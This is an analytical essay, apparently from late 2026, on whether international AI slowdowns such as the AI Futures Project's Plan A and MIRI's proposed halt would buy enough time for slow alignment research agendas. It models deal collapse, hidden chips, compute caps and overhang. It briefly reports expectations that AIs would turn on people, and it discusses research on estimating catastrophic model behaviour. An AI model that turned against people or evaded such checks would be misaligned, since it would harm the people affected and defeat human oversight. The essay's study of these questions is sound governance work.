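If a deal has a constant 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 46% chance of lasting fifteen. At 10% a year, those figures fall to 35% and 21%. Nobody knows the right rate for an AI deal, but even at 5%, it is slightly more likely than not to collapse before a fifteen-year research programme finishes.

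Kokotajlo expects the deal to look less like a treaty than like the alliance between the US and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. The two rivals cooperated closely without trusting each other, but their alliance lasted only about four years, which is a discouraging precedent for how long an AI agreement might last.

### Chips that nobody finds

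Plan A assumes that inspectors can find about 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and inspectors can trace many of the others through customer records. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Greenblatt's formula for the speed of software progress offers a rough check on the figure of "more than a decade". A project with 1.5% of the chips and as many researchers as everyone else would progress at about 15% of full speed. If AIs did all the research, labour would shrink along with the chips and the speed would be 1.5%. Work that takes a year at full speed would take between about 7 years, in the first case, and 67 years, in the second. The formula was not built for such an extreme case, but it makes "more than a decade"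 believable.

*Additional research for Plan A* says that the team remains substantially uncertain about the estimate and that its members had different intuitions about covert projects. Chip failures and spying could help the inspectors. One critic in the online discussion of *AI 2040* thought that most chips break after about five years of use and that spies would have a better than 70% chance of discovering a secret project. But a secret project could also start from stolen or published technology, which is partly why Plan A advises companies not to release the weights of their best models, the numbers that a model learns in training. On the scenario's default path, AIs go from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in only two months.

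Delaying an agreement also makes hidden chips a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not what share of the total they make up. If the world's stock of chips doubles before a deal begins, 1.5% of it will be twice as many chips.

Hidden chips are also a reason to let legal AI improve. While the monitored companies are far ahead, a cheat with 100,000 chips gains little. But Kokotajlo worries that after ten years of a complete shutdown, the same cheat might be close to automating AI research while everyone else had made no progress. Gradually raising the limit on legal AI protects against this, but leaves less time for slow research to finish.

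### A fixed cap gets looser

The rate at which better algorithms loosen a cap on training compute is easy to calculate. If a training run is K times over the cap today and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, an equally capable model will fit under the cap after

*t = ln K / ln g* years.

A run 1,000 times over the cap would take about 6.3 years to fit under it if efficiency triples every year, and about 17 years if efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year. These rates are illustrative.

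| Yearly growth in efficiency | 10 times over the cap | 100 times over | 1,000 times over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 17.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 9-fold | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |

Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency grows threefold a year, an estimate Ho and colleagues published in 2024. The current rate is probably higher, since AI now does a good deal of the research. METR found that frontier capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, although this doesn't measure efficiency directly. If efficiency were also advancing twice as fast, it would grow ninefold a year, and a training run 1,000 times over the cap today would fit under it in only about three years.

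Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations 7.2-fold by itself, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A jump like that could undermine an agreement with little warning.

Governments could lower the cap each year to keep up, but not for long. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold a year would be about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP after ten years, which sixteen H100s could perform in just over half an hour. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Better chips add to the difficulty because a banned run would need the same number of operations but fewer machines, which are easier to hide.

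This is MIRI's reason for restricting research as well as compute. The restrictions would have to make algorithmic progress about 2.7 times slower to reduce efficiency growth from threefold to 1.5-fold a year. A critic of Plan A doubted that its regulators could slow it more than twofold. He imagined an Indian company publishing too little about a new training method, and rivals in other countries copying the method before any regulator decided whether to object. With a twofold slowdown, the run that is 1,000 times over the cap would stay out of reach for about 12.6 years.

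The formula may be too pessimistic in treating efficiency as independent of the cap, since a severe shortage of compute would also slow research on algorithms. Another participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute would often provide 15 to 30 years on their own. That is more than Plan A offers, but nobody has published a model to support the guess.

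### What happens when the restrictions end

The usual objection to a pause, known as overhang, is that progress will rebound when the restrictions end, leaving people less time to react at the most dangerous moment.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the researcher Tom Davidson applies this objection to Plan A, which holds back software while the world keeps building data centres. Under the plan, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, the explosion would be 25 times as fast if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A backlog of banned algorithms could speed it up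 further. Many more companies and countries would also be able to start one, and each would be tempted to move first.

Overhang does less damage to slow research than these numbers suggest. Suppose that a deal stops progress for P years when transformative AI is T years away, and that progress is s times as fast once the deal ends. The net delay is

*D = P − T(1 − 1/s).*

With P at ten years, T at one and s at 600, D is nine years. Even an instantaneous explosion could cancel only the final year. Researchers would keep most of the serial time, but they would have almost no time to apply their results to the new systems, which is a serious problem. A short pause well before the deadline is more vulnerable to a rebound. If transformative AI is four years away and a six-month pause makes later progress just 10% faster, the rebound cancels more than four of the six months.

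One way to avoid a rebound is to lift the restrictions gradually. Plan A's rising ceiling lets companies use some of the backlog at each step. This works while the deal lasts, but Davidson worries about what happens if it breaks down.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The US would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other's armed forces could easily reach them. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival country to keep running. If the deal broke down, the new compute would be destroyed and both sides would be roughly back where they started.

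Davidson doubts that either government would bomb the other's data centres for breaking the agreement. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over. The incentives are also worse than in nuclear deterrence, where each side holds back because it fears retaliation. Here a country has to attack first, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return. By the late 2030s it would also lose the AI-run factories that made up most of its physical economy. Davidson suggests that automated systems could bomb the data centres without human approval, but either government seems unlikely to accept that.

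He leans towards stopping the growth of hardware first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could build more data centres later if this proved too restrictive, but few would tear down existing ones. However, secret projects can obtain new algorithms more easily than new data centres, and software progress may also produce models whose reasoning people cannot read.

MIRI's agreement would let owners use their chips to run existing models, but they could switch the chips back to training as soon as the deal ended. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to gain political support. They estimate that if governments instead dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

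A critic of Plan A proposed destroying the chip factories and the machines that print circuits, and estimated that rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years. For slow alignment research, this is the most attractive reply to overhang, because most of the delay would come after the treaty failed and would not depend on anyone keeping a promise. Kokotajlo thought the idea might be as good as Plan A or better, apart from the danger of a secret project. But the rebuilding time is a guess, and shutting down the chip industry would be extremely expensive.

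### The price of waiting

A long delay leaves people exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might help with. Alexander's examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing political systems. As alignment research progresses, the risk from AI falls while the accumulated risk from everything else rises, and at some point further delay does more harm than good. He thinks that point is decades away rather than centuries. The argument assumes that the world doesn't become safer by itself. Another participant in the debate expected a hundred-year pause to bring more democracy and peace, as the past century did in Europe.

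The other large drawback of a pause is that people would wait longer for AI's benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ordinary human mortality, which superintelligence might cure. He replies to the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that one could equally claim "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", as quoted by Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*. Although Bostrom did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, he finds that people alive today should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe.

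A much simpler calculation than Bostrom's shows what this depends on. Let p₀ be the chance of a fatal catastrophe without a delay, p₁ the chance with one, and d the share of people who die while waiting. If survivors live to enjoy the benefits, the delay saves more of today's population when

*(1 − p₁)(1 − d) > 1 − p₀.*

About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so d is about 7.5% for a ten-year delay. Someone who thinks p₀ is 10% should support the delay only if it brings the risk below about 2.7%. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions. If p₀ is 50% and Plan A lowers it to 15%, the delay is easily worth it, because about 79% of people would survive instead of 50%. People who agree about how to value lives can therefore still disagree about a delay because they expect it to reduce the risk by different amounts.

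The calculation also counts only people alive now. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left out the impersonal perspective, which is concerned with minimizing existential risk. Including future generations would justify a much longer wait for the same reduction in risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's position abhorrent under present circumstances.

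Under many assumptions, Bostrom finds it best to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Plan A also puts its longest pause late, but allows it to last years. Bostrom's shorter pause would help a slow research agenda very little.

A pause might also never end. MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting its halt require expert consensus, and an official who approved superintelligence too early would take more blame than one who asked for another study. Kokotajlo imagines negotiations over how to restart AI development dragging on into the 2040s with no prospect of agreement. In the meantime, governments would be tracking chips and interviewing researchers, and a longer halt would give them more time to abuse those powers. Scher and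 colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could do so, though they think a race would concentrate power far more.

### US-China talks in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about these risks, but they have not agreed to slow AI down. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It covers the technology's benefits as well as its risks (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

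The name came from the two leaders agreeing to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so it isn't evidence that they plan to limit superintelligence in the usual sense. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) said the summit produced few breakthroughs. It noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

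In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work. None of these commitments limits training, research or chips, so for now they add nothing to D. But they resemble the first stage of MIRI's proposal, which starts with confidence-building and transparency and works up to a halt.

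Reaching the later stages will be much harder. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable at present for both the US and China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most likely to attract China are the ones most likely to put off the US. Plan A's figures support his argument. According to Davidson, the American share of the world's compute would fall from about 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. A US government would have to be very worried about losing control of AI to accept that.

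Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Some of the equipment for verifying a deal doesn't exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to prepare. A domestic slowdown might gain about one year, so governments would need to start developing the equipment before the slowdown.

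## Why would more time raise the value of slow research?

A US slowdown might gain about a year, and the AI Futures Project designed its proposed US-China deal to gain about ten. Whether either makes a slow agenda more valuable depends on five premises:

1. The agenda can work. Given enough years, it would produce a method that makes transformative AI safe.
2. It probably needs more years than remain, and extra staff can't make up the difference.
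3. Faster research won't do the job by itself.
4. A delay holds back transformative AI more than it holds back the research.
5. If the method is ready in time, the companies building transformative AI will use it.

If all five premises hold, a long enough delay raises the chance that the research will matter. Most of the published argument is about why adding researchers can't make up for having fewer years. The other premises have had less attention, and some of them are weaker.

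### Two programmes with four years to go

Nobody knows exactly how many years a research programme needs, so let F(t) be the chance that it finishes within t years. If transformative AI would arrive in A years and policy delays it by d years, the chance of finishing in time rises from F(A) to F(A + d).

Suppose there are four years left to finish alignment research. A fast programme needs between one and six years, with every duration in that range equally likely, so it has a 60% chance of finishing in time. A slow programme needs between five and 25 years, also equally likely, so it has no chance. One extra year would raise the fast programme's chance to 80% and leave the slow programme's at zero. Ten extra years would raise the fast programme's chance to 100% and the slow programme's to 45%.

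A short delay therefore favours fast work. The slow programme's chance of finishing in time doesn't rise until the delay passes one year, and then it rises by five percentage points a year. The fast programme's chance rises by 20 points a year for two years, by which point the programme is certain to finish. On these numbers, the one-year delay that a single government might arrange would not help slow research. The ranges are invented, and nobody knows this precisely how long real agendas will take.

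### When delay and effort need each other

Effort can also vary. Let e be the speed of the work relative to today's. Before the deadline, a programme then does x = e(A + d) years of work, measured at today's speed, and its chance of finishing in time is F(x).

| Chance of finishing in time | No delay | One extra year | Ten extra years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast programme, today's effort | 60% | 80% | 100% |
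| Fast programme, 1.5 times the effort | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slow programme, today's effort | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Slow programme, 1.5 times the effort | 5% | 12.5% | 80% |

The extra effort adds 40 points to the fast programme without a delay, but nothing with a ten-year delay. Delay and effort are substitutes in that programme because either one is enough to finish the research. In the slow programme, the same effort adds five points without a delay and 35 with a ten-year delay. This makes delay and effort complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other.

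Differentiating F(e(A + d)) once with respect to d and once with respect to e gives the general rule. The cross-effect is

*f(x) + x f′(x),*

where f is the density of F (roughly, how likely the programme is to finish at that point) and f′ is the slope of f. Delay and effort are complements when this is positive and substitutes when it is negative. It is positive while the density is rising. It turns negative once x has passed the bulk of the distribution and the density is falling steeply.

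The simplest case is a programme that needs one breakthrough, which is equally likely to come at any moment and takes m years on average. Then F(x) = 1 − exp(−x/m), and the cross-effect is f(x)(1 − x/m). This is positive until the programme has had m years of work, when its chance of success is 63%, and negative after that. If m is 15 and transformative AI is four years away, delay and effort remain complements for any delay shorter than eleven years.

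Serial research is more like a programme that needs k breakthroughs, each of which must wait for the one before. If each takes μ years on average, the cross-effect becomes f(x)(k − x/μ), which again changes sign at the mean, kμ, whatever the number of steps. But the number of steps greatly affects how much a short delay is worth.

| What the programme needs | Done by year 4 | Done by year 5 | Done by year 14 |
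| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One breakthrough, 15 years on average | 23% | 28% | 61% |
| Five in a row, 3 years each on average | 1% | 3% | 50% |
| Anything from 1 to 10,000 years | 15% | 17% | 29% |

The programmes in the first two rows both take 15 years on average. One needs a single breakthrough, which could come at any time, so every extra year helps, and the first helps most. The other needs five steps in sequence and would finish early only if several of them went unusually quickly, so nearly all the benefit comes from the later years of a long delay.

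The last row follows *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt 2014), which considers problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to the nearest factor of ten. A rough model of these problems treats every doubling of the work as equally likely to bring success. Doubling the effort then adds 7.5 points with or without a delay, so the cross-effect is exactly zero, and someone this ignorant has no reason to think that a pause makes extra effort more valuable. Few slow agendas are likely to fit this model. Cotton-Barratt points out that people can often rule out an imminent solution even when they have no idea how hard a problem is, and a programme that has to wait for children to grow up certainly won't finish in year one. Ruling out an early finish puts most of the probability in later years, where delay and effort are complements.

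Effort here means the speed of the work, which grows more slowly than the number of people doing it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that research output rises with the number of researchers to the power 3/4. At that rate, working 1.5 times as fast takes 72% more people. To gain as much from hiring as from a ten-year delay, the slow programme would have to work 3.5 times as fast, which takes about 5.3 times as many people. Some slow agendas employ only a handful of researchers, so this would be far easier to arrange than a ten-year agreement between the US and China. If extra researchers could really replace years at this rate, slow agendas would need hiring more than a pause.

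### Why staff might not replace years

In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI offered a simple model in which more researchers can't make up for too little time. Suppose that aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that people can work on side by side, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and nobody can shorten a chain. If transformative AI is 24 years away, the project fails even with a million researchers, but with one more year a couple of hundred could finish it.

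Soares used the model to criticize researchers who defend work that speeds up AI capabilities on the grounds that it advances alignment even more. He thought most such work does more harm than good. In the model, progress on the 900 person-years doesn't make up for losing a year that the chains needed.

The earlier formula can include a chain of this kind. If s is the length of the longest chain, then x = e(A + d − s). Whenever A + d is less than s, the chance of success is zero, and extra effort can't raise it until the delay d is long enough for A + d to exceed s.

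The idea is older than Soares's model. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), MIRI founder Yudkowsky suggested that slower economic growth might be good news for "friendly AI" (FAI). He expected research on safe AI to be "mathier and more insight-based", while developers of unsafe AI could more easily combine many separate pieces of work and rely on raw computing power, so a longer wait would help safe AI more. One commenter replied that mathematicians already have institutions, such as peer review, that let many people share work that looks serial. Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, also seems to reject the claim that safety research is harder to divide up, according to an answer in the discussion *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*.

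There is very little evidence either way. Soares chose 25 years as an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured how long the chains of sequential steps are in a real alignment agenda.

The best recent argument that some research steps must happen in sequence comes from economics. A company that doubles everything in its factory can make twice as many goods, but a second research team that discovers the same idea adds nothing. Trammell (2026) concludes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only so many researchers can be useful at any given time. A robot factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers join, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

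The limit applies to AI researchers too. Many experiments consist of computations that depend on earlier ones, so more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't speed up any single experiment. Copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly, but that would only raise the limit. But Trammell mainly discusses research that makes AI more capable, so the same limit could also delay transformative AI, and it favours a pause only if alignment research has longer chains of dependent steps than capabilities research.

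Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that alignment needs time even if AIs do all the work, because at each stage of development somebody has to make sure that the next generation of AIs will be safe. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, considers human researchers "extremely scarce and slow". If alignment turns out to be hard and people have to solve it themselves, a very long delay will probably be necessary.

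Carlsmith expects that enhancing human intelligence to help with alignment would take more than a decade, because scientists must first get the technique to work, then create the enhanced people, who must then do the research. AI could help develop the technique faster, but the enhanced people would still think at the speed of a biological brain. A brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain on a computer, could run much faster. But the technology is still far off, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people are working directly on it. He would rather spend the time on automated alignment research. His essay therefore strongly supports the claim that alignment needs time, but not that slow human agendas are the best use of it.

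### Buying time for everyone else

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez thought about half of alignment researchers should try to delay AI instead of doing technical work, compared with about a fifth who were doing so at the time. This view surprised many of their colleagues. Their ways of delaying AI included testing for dangerous behaviour, running experiments that make the risks more concrete, and meeting with people at AI companies.

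Larsen and colleagues' main reason for delaying AI was that a delay gives everyone in the field more time. If 300 people work on alignment, an average researcher does one three-hundredth of the work. A year spent delaying AI is then as useful as a year of research if it postpones AI by about 29 hours. They estimated very roughly that an hour spent delaying AI is worth 1.5 to 5 hours of research. They also thought that a year gained just before the deadline would be worth more than one gained earlier, because there would be more researchers and they would know more about the systems they had to align.

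But bought time is useless unless someone is left to use it. Suppose that all researchers are equally good, that a share b of them switch to buying time, and that the whole field could gain g years if everyone switched. The total amount of research is then proportional to (1 − b)(A + gb), which is largest when

*b = ½ − A/(2g).*

The share of researchers who should switch to delaying AI is always less than half, however good they are at it. If the whole field could delay AI by fewer years than remain before it arrives, nobody should switch. If AI is ten years away and the whole field could delay it by thirty, a third of researchers should switch.

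Larsen and colleagues would reply that researchers are far from equal. They thought the best might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median, so reassigning average researchers would sacrifice little. That makes a larger shift reasonable if someone can identify the best ones. But they admitted that identifying the best among the top 10% of junior researchers is extremely hard.

The essay drew about fifty comments, many of them critical. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where it appeared, doubted that making people vaguely worried about safety would slow AI down. He thought warnings about powerful AI mostly make people want to help build it, so they can have a say in how it is used. He still thought buying time was among the best things he personally could do, but he didn't want a whole community to try it.

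One project the essay recommended was a team led by Beth Barnes that tested models for dangerous behaviour and later became METR. Larsen and colleagues hoped that, in an ideal world, its results would persuade several companies to slow down, delaying AI by several years. Four years later, companies take such tests seriously, but the steps Anthropic has announced would delay dangerous AI by days or weeks.

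### Whether the agenda can work at all

F(t) assumes that the programme will eventually succeed. If the probability that success is possible is only p, Cotton-Barratt recommends multiplying the value of the work by p. If p is 50%, the slow programme's 45% chance after a ten-year delay falls to 22.5%.

The slow programme's researchers would struggle to tell whether it could work. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) describes someone who divides effort among several approaches without knowing how good they are or how hard the problem is, so a failure could mean either a bad idea or a hard problem. Five years without a result would be no evidence either way about the slow programme, since it could not have finished sooner. After fifteen years, p, the probability that the programme can work, would have fallen from 50% to 33%. Yet the chance of success in the following year would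 have risen from 2.5% to 3.3%, because a programme that can work would have fewer years left to run. A government eleven years into a pause could therefore have good reason to think the agenda was hopeless, but also slightly more reason than before to wait another year.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much can depend on the productivity of safety research. It models an AI company that has to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling more than a year behind schedule. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than data. Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it about 5.8 times. With all the company's compute, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes at least 17. The company has 30 months, including the extra year, so it has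 enough time. If research is only half as productive, the job takes at least 34 months and the company can't finish in time.

If research achieves nothing, a pause only prolongs exposure to existing models. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start would then add a risk of nearly 3%. Gan also assumes that each month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes about 8% of all later risk, starting with the first month. A slow agenda may deliver nothing for years, so a pause that relied on it alone would add risk from exposure long before it brought any benefit.

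An agenda that misses the deadline may still have some value. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand unfinished work to the first AIs that can do research, and that without this work people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment about what to study. The programme that needs five breakthroughs in a row would complete about 1.3 of them in four years and another third of one with each extra year. If partial progress counts, even a short delay helps a little. But the handover requires AIs that can judge theoretical work well, and METR's tests suggest that current models can't, so it can't yet be relied on.

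### Whether a delay slows the research too

If a policy slowed alignment research and AI development equally, it would gain nothing. Several commenters made this objection to Yudkowsky's argument about economic growth. Katja Grace went further in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, arguing that slower growth is bad for serial research. She reasoned that growth saves people time on chores, so each researcher gets more done in a career and less work passes to a newcomer who has to start from the beginning.

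A pause in AI development is more selective than a recession, but it could still affect the speed of alignment research. If research during the delay runs at r times its normal speed, the work done by the deadline is A + rd, where d is the length of the delay and A is the work that would be done without it. At half speed, a ten-year delay gives the slow programme a 20% chance of finishing, compared with 45% at normal speed, and the delay must last two years, rather than one, before it starts to improve the programme's chances.

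Gan finds that the speed of safety research during a pause depends heavily on what happens to the chips. If a company pauses and uses all its compute to serve customers, safety research runs at half its usual speed. If the chips from capability research go to safety research instead, it runs at 2.16 times its usual speed. These results depend on Gan's assumption that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and they apply mainly to research on existing models. Theorists need few chips and growing children need none, so a pause would not change the speed of either much.

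A research ban like the one in MIRI's proposed agreement could slow theorists greatly. If it covered the theory of agents, r might fall close to zero for that agenda during the pause meant to help it.

Carlsmith thinks a halt must leave room for alignment research, including research by AIs, because a halt lasting decades would be hard to sustain. Governments would have to allow enough compute and access to capable models, and they might have to share sensitive findings with rivals. Carlsmith acknowledges that for people who expect research on today's AI to fail or to produce dangerous advances, it makes sense to stop this research too and work on enhancing human intelligence.

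### Whether developers would use the results

In 2022, Larsen and colleagues estimated a roughly 20% chance that OpenAI or DeepMind would use any given one of several known methods for aligning AI, if the technology arrived within a few years. This was a guess, and both companies have changed a lot since. Those methods were fairly practical, but a result from the theory of agents might require a company to abandon the way it builds models, which would be much harder to accept.

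A commenter on the essay argued that getting companies to adopt alignment methods should count as a main benefit of working with them. Larsen and colleagues had treated it as a side benefit. The commenter seems right, because raising the chance of adoption from 20% to 40% doubles the value of every programme that finishes in time, without requiring extra years.

A delay could also make adoption less likely, because if only the more careful companies slow down, a less careful one may build transformative AI first. Larsen and colleagues accepted some of this risk in return for a better chance of finding a solution, though Larsen considered the risk the best argument against their proposal. In the two-programme example, a one-year delay raises the fast programme's chance of finishing from 60% to 80%, which is worthwhile unless the chance of adoption falls by more than a quarter. The slow programme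 has no chance of finishing unless the delay is longer than a year, so any such delay is an improvement as long as someone might use the result.

Combining these probabilities helps show whether slow research is worth waiting for. After two years of delay, the fast programme is certain to have finished, and each further year adds five percentage points to the slow programme's chance of finishing. Slow research helps only if its agenda can work (a 50% chance) and its results are adopted (a 20% chance), which reduces the five points to half a point. If there is also a 50% chance that the fast programme's method is enough by itself, each extra year of waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

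A quarter of a point is too little for someone who counts only the lives of people alive today, since about 0.75% of them die in each year of waiting. But it is enough for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, because Carlsmith estimates the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at only about 0.1%.

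## How many years do the slow agendas need?

Researchers on slow agendas seldom say how long they expect to need, though a hypothetical programme of five to 25 years makes a convenient example. Their published estimates are mostly a couple of probabilities, one guess that its author has little confidence in, and a minimum based on how long children take to grow up.

### Theories of agents

*The Plan*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, had two main steps: clear up the basic confusions about what an agent is, then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. Wentworth gave it a better than even chance of working in time. At the time, he expected AI with broadly human-level abilities in about 10 to 15 years, so he presumably thought the work would take around a decade. By 2024 he thought only two or three years might be left if the excitement about AI was justified. In that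 case, he wrote, any good outcome would probably require AI to do much of the alignment research.

Abram Demski works on the narrower question of when an agent can trust a changed version of itself to keep its goals. According to his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he trained four newcomers in 2025, two of whom became co-authors of a paper he had drafted the year before. By rough counts, between one and ten people work on this question. No one seems to have published an estimate of when they might answer it.

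Vanessa Kosoy's *learning-theoretic agenda* is a more specific attempt at a theory of agents. It starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of about 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations count for more, and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs never stop and no algorithm can identify them all. AIXI also assumes that the world is simpler than the agent, and Kosoy says in Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that it would be very unsafe if anyone could build it.

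Kosoy wants to repair AIXI one assumption at a time. She is looking for a set of hypotheses rich enough to describe the real world but simple enough for an algorithm to learn from quickly. She also needs agents that can act well when no hypothesis they can hold fully describes the world. For this she developed *infra-Bayesianism*, in which an agent works with partial descriptions of the world and picks the plan with the best worst-case outcome.

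If the agenda succeeds, it will provide a precise definition of an aligned agent and an algorithm that provably meets that definition under stated assumptions. Without a proof, the safety argument might rest on well-supported conjectures, as much of cryptography does. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes one candidate, Physicalist Superimitation, which should reliably learn a user's values and act on them, but so far it is only a hypothesis.

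Researchers would then have to apply the theory to real AI systems. Kosoy sees three ways to do this: somebody could work out a theory of deep learning that connects to hers, somebody could build a new kind of AI from her theory, or engineers could design systems by analogy with simple algorithms that have proofs. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy* she adds a stage of low-risk experiments. If an experiment reveals a problem, researchers go back to the theory, so even a complete list of today's open problems wouldn't show how long the programme will take. She writes that there is "a long way to go" before the theory is ready for those experiments, but doesn't estimate how many years that will take.

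A crude substitute for an estimate is to treat today as a random moment in the programme's life. If it has already run for n years and will finish eventually, the chance that it finishes within another t years is

*t / (n + t).*

Kosoy has worked on these questions for about twelve years. The rule gives a 25% chance of finishing within four years, 29% within five and 54% within fourteen. The first two figures look much too high for a programme still far from its first tests. The rule uses no information about the research itself, which is reasonable because little is available.

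A shortage of staff may be easier to fix than a shortage of time. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding application, describes a group of two people that had spent about $400,000 in the past year. She wanted to hire a third researcher, but the application raised nothing. Kosoy still announced two papers in the spring and early summer of 2025, and at the end of that year ALTER (2025), the Israeli organisation where she directs AI research, reported further progress.

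### Formal explanations of neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to predict how often an AI model will do something catastrophic without waiting to see it happen. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18, so a tester who simply ran the model would need roughly 10^18 attempts to measure it. A tester who knew about the three conditions could estimate the chance of each from about a million attempts and multiply the results.

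ARC hopes to find an algorithm that exploits structure like this automatically, even when the explanation is as large as the network and no person could read it. A developer could then estimate the chance of catastrophe during training and train the model to reduce it. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists what this would take:

- estimators that work on many kinds of network without relying on samples of their behaviour
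- tools that spot structure as training adds it to a network
- a way to handle real-world inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot
- a mathematical definition of good behaviour to train towards

ARC has made the most visible progress on the estimators. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports a method that beats sampling on simple, wide, untrained networks with random weights. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would extend the result to trained networks, and Hilton expects it to be "much more difficult".

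ARC's work doesn't fit the usual picture of a slow agenda very well, because more researchers could replace some of the years it needs, at least in the search for new estimators. Winer calls this search "extremely parallelizable", since one academic could work on transformers while another works on some system from physics.

Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before "broadly superhuman AI" makes human researchers obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, separate what a model has learned about the world from how it computes, and answer questions about its behaviour that sampling cannot answer.

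The 10% is hard to convert into a number of years because ARC could fail for reasons other than lack of time. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computations have good explanations. He gives less than a 50% chance to a riskier assumption, that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it. If that assumption is false, a longer pause wouldn't help. So even with an unlimited delay, this approach would have less than a 50% chance of success.

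A government might at least find out early whether ARC's approach is worth waiting for. Christiano thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will realise this within 6 to 12 months.

ARC has also provided some of the best evidence on how AI could change the timetable. Its researchers had conjectured that a good estimator can always do strictly better than random sampling. The squared error of sampling after n samples is proportional to 1/n, so its sum over all n is infinite, and they conjectured that some estimator could always keep the corresponding sum finite. Nobody has a formal definition of the explanations ARC is looking for, so the conjecture, if true, might have helped by giving ARC a precise target to hand to AI systems.

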